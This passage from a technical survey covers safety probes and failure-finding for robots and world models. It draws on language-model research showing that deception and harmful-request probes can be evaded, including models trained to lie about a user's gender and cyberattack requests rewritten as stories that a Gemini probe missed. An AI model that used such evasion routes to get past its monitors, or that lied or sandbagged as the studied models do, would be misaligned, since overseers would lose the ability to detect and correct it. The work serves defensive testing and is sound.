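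A third rule for choosing components used no labels from the new data. A language model looked at the eight training examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components with the top rating in two rounds. This raised the AUC to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, closing 78 percent of the gap to the search that used labels. On deliberate underperformance, the AUC reached only 0.662, closing 25 percent of the gap.

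According to their descriptions, the components that the original probe relied on seem to capture surface features of the role-playing scenarios, while those that transfer seem to capture a more abstract contrast. Yoo and Skapars did not test this by removing components from the running model, and they used only one model and one training set. But a robot's spill probe could also rely on a surface feature if the arm always took a certain posture before the recorded spills. A direction that encodes the posture would work well on the held-out set and fail with a policy that spills from a different posture.

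### How to make a bread

Research on probes for harmful requests shows more directly that probes can score high by relying on surface patterns. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of several language models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out requests from the same datasets. On harmful requests from two other datasets, the probes recognized at most 43 percent, and in one case none. These figures use a fixed threshold, so they don't measure how well the probes still ranked harmful requests above ordinary ones.

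A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using the language model, was usually more than 95 percent accurate on the original datasets. Accuracy on those datasets therefore can't show whether a probe recognizes harm or only typical wording.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the probes responded to the harmful content of requests or to their structure by replacing the content and keeping the structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of these harmless requests as harmless. When the researchers reworded the requests while keeping their meaning, the share rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

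The language models did much better when the researchers asked them to classify the original requests, with at least 96 percent accuracy on each dataset. This is good evidence that the models can recognize harm, but it does not prove that the activations the probe read already contained the answer, because a model does further computation when someone asks it a question.

### Long prompts in Gemini

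Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied a different shift, in prompt length, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used short prompts to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request accompanied large amounts of ordinary code. The table shows four of the probe designs, with false alarm rates measured on long prompts from ordinary coding traffic.

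| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average of any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The linear probe failed because it averages over the whole prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 900 tokens accounts for a thousandth of the average, so even a very high score on the request barely changes the result. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but long harmless prompts then have many more chances to produce one high score by accident. The planner with 200 unsafe routes similarly had many chances for its probe to make an error. The ten-token average is a compromise between the two methods, and Kramár and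 colleagues selected it for further tests.

Training on long prompts instead also worked, with 1.3 percent of long attacks missed, but it took 22 times as much compute.

Because attacks are rare, the thresholds were chosen with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question counted less than half as much as a miss, because an occasional one was considered acceptable. The thresholds were set on data that differed from the test data, which makes the test more realistic than an ordinary held-out split.

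The selected probe still missed 42 percent of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of the total, to a full language model gave a lower overall error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini.

### Models trained to lie

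The staged lies so far mostly came from instructions or pressure in the prompt. A model might also learn to lie during training, and Cooney and colleagues built 13 models to test this case. One believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating into French but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only replies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

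The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues was retrained for each model, still on the staged statements. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on lies induced by prompts and 0.52 on lies induced by training. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still scored lies somewhat higher than honest replies, but the threshold, which was set using ordinary replies, no longer separated the two.

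Cooney and colleagues then instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, without any extra training. The probe's balanced accuracy was already at chance (0.50), so an unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make it fail. Another probe, which reads the activations after the question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 in this test but did worse on the models trained to hide the user's gender. The training itself seems to have caused that probe's drop.

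Later results were more favourable. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found that larger probes trained on more varied off-policy data carried over to on-policy behaviour. However, training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable.

### Labels for lies and labels for spills

The tests on language models suggest three checks for robots. Engineers can leave one kind of spill out of the training data and test the probe on it, as Goyal and colleagues did with lies. They can set the threshold on data from one source and measure misses on data from another. They can also vary the length of the recording, because averaging over a ten-minute run would hide a one-second spill, as it hid an attack in a long prompt.

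Probes in both fields struggle to give early warning. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), probes trained on synthetic reasoning about a dilemma could detect a model's decision as it formed during the model's own reasoning, but their readings from before the reasoning began carried no information about the outcome. Kim and colleagues' rice probe likewise recognized spilled grains far better than it predicted a spill.

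Deception probes read activations that the model computes from existing text, so they resemble probes on observed latents. These tests have no counterpart to imagined latents.

The labels differ even more. A simulator can compute whether a stack of crates leans by 10 degrees under any policy, so engineers can label the states a new policy visits, measure the miss rate and fit a new probe if necessary. On a real robot, they may need an extra sensor or a person to watch the recordings, but whether the stack leans that far still has a definite answer.

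Labelling a statement as a lie requires establishing what the model believed. Cooney and colleagues note that this is itself a form of lie detection, so test sets contain only the lies that some method can already find. The labels can also contain ordinary errors. In one public dataset, a reply counts as a lie if the model gives a wrong answer in a harmful context after giving the right one elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct, and in the examples labelled as lies, it disagreed with 34 percent of them.

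Researchers often avoid part of the problem by choosing a narrower target. Zhang and colleagues label whether a report misleads the user given what the log shows, and make no claim about intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues label statements the model believes are false, and mostly use cases where the conversation contains the truth. A probe trained on such labels may miss a reply that is true but meant to mislead.

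A simulator also lets engineers choose which cases to label. They can set a stack at 9 degrees and at 11 and know which side of the limit each is on, but they have no comparable way to put a language model just short of intending to deceive.

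## Collecting labelled states close to a violation

Ordinary recordings contain few states near a safety predicate's limit. If the warehouse script keeps almost every stack's tilt below 3 degrees, most labels are for nearly upright, safe stacks. A probe that placed the 10-degree limit at 5 or 15 degrees would then get almost the same held-out score as one that placed it correctly. Engineers can narrow the range of limits that fit the data by labelling near-violation states, which a small change or a few actions would make unsafe. The resulting data no longer reflect how often unsafe states occur, so the probe's output may need a correction.

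### Restarts, queries and tilted sampling

With a simulator, engineers can save the complete state whenever a stack reaches 8 degrees, then continue from it many times with different random disturbances. Some continuations pass the limit and others recover, which gives labelled examples of both outcomes. The continuations can also use a new policy. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) does this for a simulated wireless network, restarting from states close to a breakdown to compare recovery policies. The saved states still come from the old policy, so they omit any dangerous states that only the new one would reach.

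In active querying, engineers label the states where the probe is least certain, usually those with a predicted risk near one half. Suppose an unknown limit lies somewhere in a 16-degree range. If each new label tests the middle of the remaining range, ten labels locate the limit to within a sixty-fourth of a degree. Evenly spaced labels would take about 1,000. Active querying reduces the number of labels by less in a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, where the boundary is a surface rather than a single number.

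Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, used a simple form of querying for a simulated arm that picks up objects and puts them down. The first 10,000 trials covered eight conditions evenly, including friction and the object's mass. Another 10,000 concentrated on the ranges where the arm had succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. A simple failure classifier reached an AUC of 0.780 on all 20,000 trials, compared with 0.754 on the first 10,000 alone. The gain is small, and the test data probably changed along with the training data, so the two figures are hard to compare.

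Querying by uncertainty does not find states where the probe is confident and wrong. On the loading ramp, the tilted camera shows an upright stack, so the probe predicts low risk and the engineers never ask for a label. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) notes that standard neural networks do not directly provide reliable uncertainty estimates, and that querying by uncertainty with them usually requires an ensemble or a similar addition.

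Engineers can also make failures more common by changing the disturbances. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. If p(x) is the probability of a sequence of errors x, the ideal sampler draws from

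p*(x) ∝ p(x) if x causes a collision, and 0 otherwise

so that likely collisions appear more often than far-fetched ones. The researchers tried two approximations. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses the errors, with a penalty for unlikely errors and for runs without a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the 30 percent of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together.

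| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Stress testing produced a collision in nearly every run, but the collisions tended to follow a similar pattern. The diffusion method produced nine collisions, which were more varied and resulted from errors that were much more likely to occur. It also produced ten near misses, which could give a probe safe examples close to the limit. Both methods needed 1,000 training runs first.

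### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, who were studying particle transmission.

Suppose a stack falls in one run out of a million. The engineers choose six levels of lean, the last of which is a fall, so that a run that has reached one level has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next. They start 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first level. They save the simulator's state when each of those runs reaches it, draw 1,000 new starting points from the saved states, and continue with fresh randomness until each run reaches the second level or ends. After six such stages, they multiply the fractions of runs that reached each level to estimate the probability of a fall.

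P(fall) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆ = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶

The relative error is the standard deviation of this estimate divided by the true probability. If the stages are independent and each has M runs, López gives the approximation

relative error ≈ √( Σ (1 − pₖ) / (pₖM) ) = √( 6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) ) ≈ 23%

The relative error of plain sampling with N complete runs is √((1 − p)/(pN)). If p is one in a million, plain sampling needs about 18.5 million runs to reach the same 23 percent relative error, while splitting needs 6,000 runs, most of them shorter.

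For training a probe, the saved states matter more than the estimate. The last stage yields about 100 falls, whereas 6,000 plain runs would have a 0.6 percent chance of producing even one. But the 100 falls are not independent, because many share an early history. Even under ideal assumptions, they descend from only about 27 of the 100 runs that passed the first level. Treating them as 100 separate incidents would make the upper limit on the miss rate too low.

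Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, call the assumption of exact, independent sampling at each level "a severe limitation" in practice, and treat results that rely on it as the best performance the method could reach. Accuracy also depends on where the levels are set. If one stage had a probability of 0.001 and three others had 0.1, the relative error would rise to about 100 percent. Adaptive versions therefore set each level as they go, for instance at the score that the best tenth of runs exceed. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) finds that, with many runs, these levels give the same accuracy as the best fixed ones.

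In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied adaptive splitting to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that interprets camera images with neural networks. They varied the weather and the behaviour of five other vehicles, kept the most dangerous combinations, changed those slightly and ran them again from the start. They scored each ten-second drive by its shortest time to collision and counted anything below 0.1 seconds as a failure. The estimated failure rate was one in 10,000 simulations, or about one in 1,250 miles, although the simulated car lacked the radar that most cars with OpenPilot have. Splitting reduced the variance up to tenfold for the rarest events, but plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than one in 1,000.

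*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) builds an estimator for language models on adaptive splitting and uses gradients to move the copied samples apart.

### Correcting for enriched data

A probe trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe states overestimates the risk when unsafe states are rare. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a latent state z is unsafe are

odds(unsafe | z) = [ p(z | unsafe) / p(z | safe) ] × [ share unsafe / share safe ]

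In the balanced training data, the second factor is 1. In the warehouse, where 0.5 percent of states are unsafe, it is 0.005/0.995. Its natural logarithm is −5.3, so the engineers must subtract 5.3 from the probe's log-odds. A score of 0.90 has log-odds of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2. Subtracting 5.3 gives −3.1, or a risk of about 4 percent. A state with a true risk of 50 percent would get an uncorrected score of 0.995.

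The subtraction does not change how the probe ranks states, so the AUC stays the same. It matters when a filter compares the score with a tolerated risk, or when engineers combine the score with the cost of an accident.

The subtraction applies when the engineers enriched the data by selecting examples by label, for instance by keeping every unsafe state and a random sample of safe ones. If they selected by the classifier's inputs, no subtraction is needed. In Kim's experiment, the share of failures fell from 67 percent in the arm's first 10,000 trials to 51 percent in all 20,000. But the chance of failure for given inputs, such as friction and mass, was the same in both batches, so shifting every score by a constant would introduce an error.

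Near-violation sampling often falls between these two cases. A simulator can select stacks by their true lean, which the latent state may encode only roughly. The safe examples then include far too many stacks at 9 degrees, and a constant correction cannot fix this. The engineers need importance weights, which splitting produces as a by-product. If each stage has probability 0.1, a run that starts in the sixth stage has one hundred-thousandth the weight of an ordinary run. The weights recover the old policy's state distribution, so a new policy needs its own splitting run.

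### Collecting data where the world model errs

Besides looking for dangerous states, engineers can look for states where the world model predicts badly. Hansen and Wang (2026) did this on a large scale in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but differs from what happens. Their dataset, MMBench2, has 427 hours of video, with actions and rewards recorded, from 210 simulated tasks that include robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten.

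The model can decode a latent state back into an image. To predict the next latent, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in several steps. Hansen and Wang derive three error predictors from this process, none of which needs labels or further training:

- The round-trip residual is ‖ẑ − enc(dec(ẑ))‖. The model decodes the predicted latent ẑ into an image and encodes that image again. If the latent describes a garbled scene, the second latent tends to differ from the first.
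- Flow instability measures how much the model's estimate of the finished latent still changes during the second half of the noise-removal steps.
- Inter-seed variance is the spread among predictions that start from different random noise but have the same past and action.

All three predictors rise when a scene has a lot of movement, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical change between frames. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each predictor had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the predicted video.

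They then used coverage in two ways. First, they changed how often training used each task. The 20 tasks with the most frames made up 26 percent of the data, and the 20 with the fewest made up 0.7 percent. Sampling every task equally raised the share of the smallest 20 to about 10 percent. After further training on this mix, predicted video improved by 0.88 decibels, equivalent to about 18 percent less squared error per pixel. The predictions also became more sensitive to the robot's actions.

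The second was to collect new data. A planner proposed action sequences, the world model predicted their results, and the simulator carried out the sequence with the highest round-trip residual. Hansen and Wang collected 50 such trajectories for each of the ten unseen tasks and for ten familiar ones, and fine-tuned the model on them. For comparison, they repeated this with 50 trajectories per task from other sources. The table shows the results on the unseen tasks. Video quality is measured relative to repeating the last frame, and the planning score runs from 0 to 1.

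| Source of new data | Predicted video, decibels | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| High predicted error | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policies | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources together | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Targeted collection reached 90 percent of the score obtained with expert or human data, but only 57 percent of the improvement that such data gave over no new data. Data from random actions made the predicted video much better but lowered the planning score, so an engineer who looked only at average prediction error would have misjudged its value. Each planning score comes from three episodes per task. On the ten familiar tasks, the combined data scored lower than the targeted data alone, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

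Hansen and Wang did not test safety labels, failure probes or safety filters. Their sampling balances data across tasks but not between safe and unsafe states within a task, and the planner seeks prediction errors whether or not they matter for safety. It might collect its 50 trajectories in a harmless but visually confusing corner of a warehouse. A version for safety could select sequences that are both poorly predicted and close to a violation. They also leave open whether the results extend to larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors and an incomplete view.

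### Errors that more coverage may not fix

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is inherently a data coverage issue, but their comparison of warning signals only partly supports this. The number of frames recorded for a task hardly predicted failures, with an AUC of 0.53 for rollouts no better than a repeated frame and 0.60 for predictions that ignored the action. Frame count is a crude measure of coverage, since a thousand near-identical frames cover very little. Distance to the nearest training examples measures coverage more directly and did better, at 0.73 and 0.81, but still worse than the three predictors. The amount of movement alone reached 0.93 for the failed rollouts, matching the predictors, so some scenes may simply be harder to predict.

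In several experiments from earlier sections, confident errors had other causes. In the Wall recordings that Tian and colleagues used, the stored positions did not match the images, and more recordings with the same fault would have reinforced the error. In Kim and colleagues' hot-zone simulation, 4,000 drives covered the whole area, but the colour images did not show the vehicle's heat while it was in the zone.

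The slippery patch in Cao and Bansal was a gap in coverage, and drives across it would probably have helped. But ensemble disagreement stayed low there, so a collection method guided by disagreement would not have targeted it. The attractor effect can hide a gap in the same way, because it returns an imagined rollout to familiar states. Inter-seed variance is no more reliable for finding gaps, since all its predictions come from one network and share any false rule that network has learned.

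In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) studied such silent errors in two navigation tasks. They trained a separate network on real transitions to estimate whether a predicted latent could follow from the current one. It distinguished accurate from inaccurate predictions with an AUC of 0.80 in one task and 0.69 in the other, and stopped improving after a few hundred training trajectories. Moving the predicted latents towards more plausible values reduced their error by only 6.4 and 3.0 percent. Some of the error replaces the correct state with another valid one, such as the agent standing slightly further along a corridor, so the predicted latent alone doesn't show that it is wrong.

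This result shows a limit on what warning signals can find, but it does not show that more data would fail to help. Alrasheed and colleagues expect retraining on detected errors to be effective. Because the signals can miss errors, engineers who use them to collect data should also label some randomly chosen states from the new policy, including states where every warning signal is low.

### More failures of the known kinds

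One objection is that sampling near known violations mainly finds more violations of the same kinds. Splitting by lean angle produces many slowly tipping stacks. A stack that falls because the robot clips a shelf stands upright until the impact, so the early levels don't help find it, and one of the first 1,000 runs would have to hit the shelf by chance. A probe trained on the resulting data could have a very low miss rate for tipping and still miss every shelf collision. The alarm that Feldman and colleagues calibrated on crashes from one side of a room had this weakness when the crashes happened on the other side.

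One way to find more kinds of failure is to use a score that many of them affect. Norden and colleagues used only time to collision, yet the failures they found fell into four groups, in rain or direct sunlight and at low or high relative speed. They had varied the weather at random without specifying which weather was dangerous. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera and the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty, but the planner accelerated into the car ahead. A test of the vision system alone would have missed this failure. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples and how far the copies move from the originals limit which kinds of failure splitting finds.

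Engineers can also measure how varied the failures are. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) scores a generator of simulated crashes by how much of the range of true failures it reproduces. This score requires a reference set of failures, so it cannot reveal kinds of failure missing from that set.

Reserving part of the budget for broad sampling also helps. Kim first sampled evenly and found timeouts, lost grips, collisions and missed grasps, then concentrated on the boundary in a second stage. But Kim chose the second stage's ranges from the average success for each condition separately, so that stage could have missed a small group of failures inside a mostly safe range.

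None of these replies covers failures that the simulator cannot produce. A robot policy that Kim fine-tuned succeeded in 97.65 percent of trials in one simulator but in none of 68 scenarios in another. All seven learned policies in the comparison failed all 68, perhaps partly because of how they were connected to the second simulator. Even so, labels from one simulator may describe different failures from those of the real robot.

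### Failures on real hardware

Real robots produce few failures, and operators usually cut them short. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) had at most 11 failures for training on a stove task and 14 on a task with cups, and its failure detectors reached AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60. To test whether the small samples were the cause, the researchers trained detectors on equally small samples from simulated runs of another policy, and these reached 0.86 to 1.00. The researchers attribute the gap to how much of each failure was recorded. In simulation, about two thirds of the frames in a failed run came after the failure began. On the robot, the operator stopped the run about two seconds after the failure began, so only 9 to 14 percent of the frames came after that point.

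Letting failures continue would therefore raise the score but might not give earlier warning, as with the rice probe. For a safety filter, the extra recording time is better used just before the failure.

Engineers can often record a violation without the damage it would normally cause. A tether could catch the warehouse stack at 15 degrees, well past the 10-degree limit but before it falls, and foam crates would limit the damage from any remaining accidents. Kim and colleagues deliberately produced 50 rice spills, which required little more than cleaning up. Automatic resets save labour. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes an earlier system that used them to collect about 2,000 trajectories in roughly two hours, but describes even that as hard to scale.

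Another option is to turn one real failure into many simulated ones. *Fail2Progress* (2025) searches for simulator states that would have produced what the robot's sensors recorded just before the failure, and favours those from which its model can learn most. Engineers without a simulator can start imagined rollouts in the world model from recorded data. Kim and colleagues trained their wax filter on such rollouts, each up to 16 steps long and starting from a random five-step segment of the recordings. Starting from segments just before a violation would make more of the rollouts dangerous, but the labels would come from the existing failure classifier, so they could repeat its mistakes.

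Training only on safe runs, as UNISafe does in the car task, avoids having to collect failures. However, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that guaranteeing a detection rate would still require failed runs for calibration.

Before collecting more failures, engineers can check whether the encoder separates the ones they have from safe transitions. Mootz and colleagues divide the latent space into cells and find the safe transitions that share a cell with an unsafe one. They prove that a filter with one decision per cell can reject every unsafe transition in the data only if it also rejects all of these safe ones. If they make up a large share of the safe transitions, the engineers need a different encoder or another sensor, not more labels.

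## Adversarial search for states the probe gets wrong

Sampling near a limit reveals a probe's errors only if they lie near that limit. An adversarial search looks directly for states that are unsafe and that the probe calls safe. Let g(s) be the true safety margin in state s, negative if the state is unsafe. For the warehouse robot, it is 10 degrees minus the stack's lean. Let p(z) be the probe's score for latent state z, positive if the probe answers "safe". The search picks a start and a series of actions that take the robot to a state s with latent z, and tries to bring

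max{ g(s), −p(z) }

below zero. It succeeds only if the stack really leans too far and the probe still calls it safe. The formula also ranks failed attempts, provided both terms are on a similar scale. A stack that leans by 9 degrees and passes the probe scores 1, which is closer to success than an upright stack at 10.

To test the probe as a planner uses it, engineers would score the imagined latent ẑ instead of z.

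### Latents, images and actions

| What the search changes | Cost of one attempt | Can the state occur? | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | One pass through the probe | Often unknown | Copied from a nearby example |
| Camera image | One pass through the encoder and probe | Only if a camera could take that image | Usually the unaltered scene |
| Start and actions | A full simulator run | Yes, in the simulator | Computed from the true state |

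Searching latent vectors is fast because the probe is small and the search can follow its gradient. But the vector it finds may be unrealizable, meaning that no physical situation produces it. For instance, it might encode a raised gripper together with the joint angles of a lowered arm. Closeness to the training data doesn't show that a vector is realizable, since the failing plans that Tian and colleagues studied also had predicted end states that looked ordinary.

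In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared two sources of hard training examples for a world model. In one, they shifted recorded latents and actions slightly in the direction that most increased prediction error, and kept the recorded next latent as the target. In the other, they ran the planner's plans in a simulator and trained on what happened. Training on the shifted examples raised a gradient-based planner's success on the Wall task from 80 to 96 percent, while training on the simulator runs left it at 80. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the gain to a smoother planning objective.

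That result concerns planning. Keeping the old target is riskier for a safety probe, because a small shift may turn the latent of a stack at 9.9 degrees into that of a stack at 10.1. The old label "safe" would then be wrong at the limit.

A gradient search can also fail, regardless of the probe's accuracy, if the probe squeezes its output between 0 and 1. The output then hardly changes where the probe is confident, so the gradient gives the search almost no direction. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) favors a function with an unbounded, signed output for this reason. Engineers can avoid the problem by searching on the probe's raw score.

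A search over images always produces a valid input for the encoder, but the image may not show a plausible scene. *BadWorld* (2026) uses gradients to find image changes that mislead video world models, and draws a new camera path at every step so that the change works for more than one path. Another option is to change the scene itself and render it again. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for slightly deformed objects that robots fail to handle in simulation, and confirmed that such shapes also cause failures on real robots.

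Only a simulator run gives both a reachable state and a reliable label. A practical compromise is to find candidates with a fast search and keep those that the simulator confirms.

### The search loop

A search can improve a probe as well as test it:

1. Propose starts and actions that might produce a miss.
2. Run them in the simulator.
3. Label each state from the simulator's true values.
4. Add the labelled states to the ordinary training data and retrain the probe.
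5. Search again, now against the retrained probe.

Before retraining, engineers should check where the error arose. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information was corrupted. If the encoder gives a leaning stack and an upright one the same latent, as in Mootz and colleagues' block example, a new label can only make the probe flag both stacks. If the imagined latent shows the wrong future, engineers should use the new data to train the world model.

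The final test needs a separate search whose results never enter the training set, preferably one that uses a different method. A retrained probe will probably do well on the failures it was trained on and on near copies of them.

In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of this kind against a video world model of Minecraft. A policy plays the real game while the model predicts the result of the same actions, and the policy earns a reward for the model's prediction errors. The model then trains on an equal mix of ordinary recordings and trajectories the policy found. Güzel and colleagues trained six versions of the policy and tested each resulting model only on trajectories other versions had found. The best model's error fell by 17 percent on this test. A model with the same amount of extra training on an ordinary policy's play achieved about 70 percent of that improvement,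 so the adversary accounted for the rest. This test was weaker than an independent search would have been, because each version ran only once and all six used the same search method.

The loop also needs to limit how strangely the policy behaves. Güzel and colleagues penalized the policy for departing from a fixed policy pretrained to play the game. With a weak penalty, it learned to swing the camera wildly, which produced large errors but little useful training data. In a test of a safety probe, the limit should still allow everything a new planner might do, or the search will miss the states that matter most.

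### Learning from weaker agents

Random proposals find too few failures to be useful when failures are very rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this problem for trained controllers. The final controller failed too rarely to provide examples, so they used training records from earlier versions, which failed often. From these records they trained a network to predict the probability of failure, given a start and a description of the controller, such as how long it had trained. To test the final controller, they drew many random starts, ran the controller from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until it failed. This method works even if the predictions are far too high overall, as long as they rank the starts well.

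In one experiment, the controller drove a car in a racing simulator. The starting condition was the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counted as failure. In the other, the controller had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, starting from varied postures, and a fall counted as failure. The table gives medians over five controllers for each task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
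| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random starts | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The humanoid controller had trained on just under 300,000 runs. Testing it on another 300,000 random runs would still have had a 7 percent chance of finding no failures.

Uesato and colleagues also reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. The reruns found no failures in one humanoid controller, which had learned to handle those conditions but still failed under others. This is another reason to keep the final test separate.

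A search that prefers difficult starts makes failures look too common. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues drew ordinary starts and accepted each with probability √f(x). If C is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n accepted runs is

estimate = (Z/n) Σ C / √f(x)

where Z is the share of ordinary starts accepted, which they can compute without running the controller. Let d(x) be how common start x is and f*(x) its true failure probability. The average value of the estimate is then

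Σ [d(x)√f(x) / Z] · f*(x) · [Z / √f(x)] = Σ d(x) f*(x)

The predictor cancels out, leaving the true failure rate. A poor predictor therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as f is never zero where a failure is possible. The square root gives the lowest variance when the predictor is correct.

Suppose 1 percent of the warehouse robot's starts have an off-centre crate, and the probe misses a leaning stack in 4 percent of runs from those starts and 0.01 percent of runs from all others. With a correct predictor, the test accepts 20 percent of the off-centre starts and 1 percent of the others. The engineers see about seven misses in 1,000 runs from accepted starts, compared with one in 2,000 runs from random starts. A miss from an off-centre start adds 0.06 to the weighted sum and any other miss adds 1.2, so the estimate still averages to the true miss rate of 0.05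 percent.

The method is weakest when the predictor wrongly rates a starting state as easy. The test then rarely includes that state, so the estimated failure rate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high. Uesato and colleagues checked for this by measuring the true failure rates with millions of random runs. To come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 percent confidence, their method needed 750 runs for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, while random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000.

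They acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final controller fails in ways that look nothing like the earlier failures.

The same approach could test a probe if weaker probes, trained on fewer recordings, replaced the weaker controllers. It should work well for the loading ramp, where the tilted camera hides the lean from both weak and strong probes. It would work less well for errors that appear only in the final probe.

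### The most likely near-collision

Some failures require such unlikely events that engineers can do little about them. For example, almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing, one of the methods in Warner and colleagues' truck experiment, therefore searches for the most likely path to a failure.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects an impending collision between aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. They counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the simulation, pilots respond to the first instruction after five seconds, and the search controls their random manoeuvres. It collects these rewards:

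- at every step, the logarithm of the manoeuvre's probability density
- at the end, a bonus for a near-collision, or a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a near-collision, the most likely one gets the highest total. The distance penalty lets the search rank harmless runs by how close they came to a near-collision. The search steers each run by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so it doesn't need access to the internal state of ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues had only as a compiled program.

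The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations, using 2,000 simulated runs for each. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilots' five-second delay, so following the instruction brought them closer together. With three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions from 100 starting situations. In some of them, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, a fault the developers already knew about.

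The search was designed to cause collisions, so 18 and 25 percent are not collision rates. The rates came from separate random simulations of about 75 million encounters, in which near-collisions occurred in 3.6 per 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 per 10,000 with the older system, TCAS.

Lee and colleagues also searched for cases where only one of the two systems failed. They found near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X from 10 of 2,700 starts, and near-collisions that occurred only with TCAS from 22. After retraining a probe, engineers could use this method to look for unsafe states that the old probe caught and the new one misses.

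*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) is a follow-up on self-driving cars. Its search, based on deep reinforcement learning, found more probable failures than the tree search used for ACAS X, and did so more efficiently.

### Harder to break, but still breakable

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022) tested how much the loop improves a classifier. They trained a language model to recognize whether the next sentence of a story describes an injury to a character. Contractors then wrote sentences describing injuries that the classifier missed, and another language model paraphrased these to produce more examples. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the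 classifier's injury score.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
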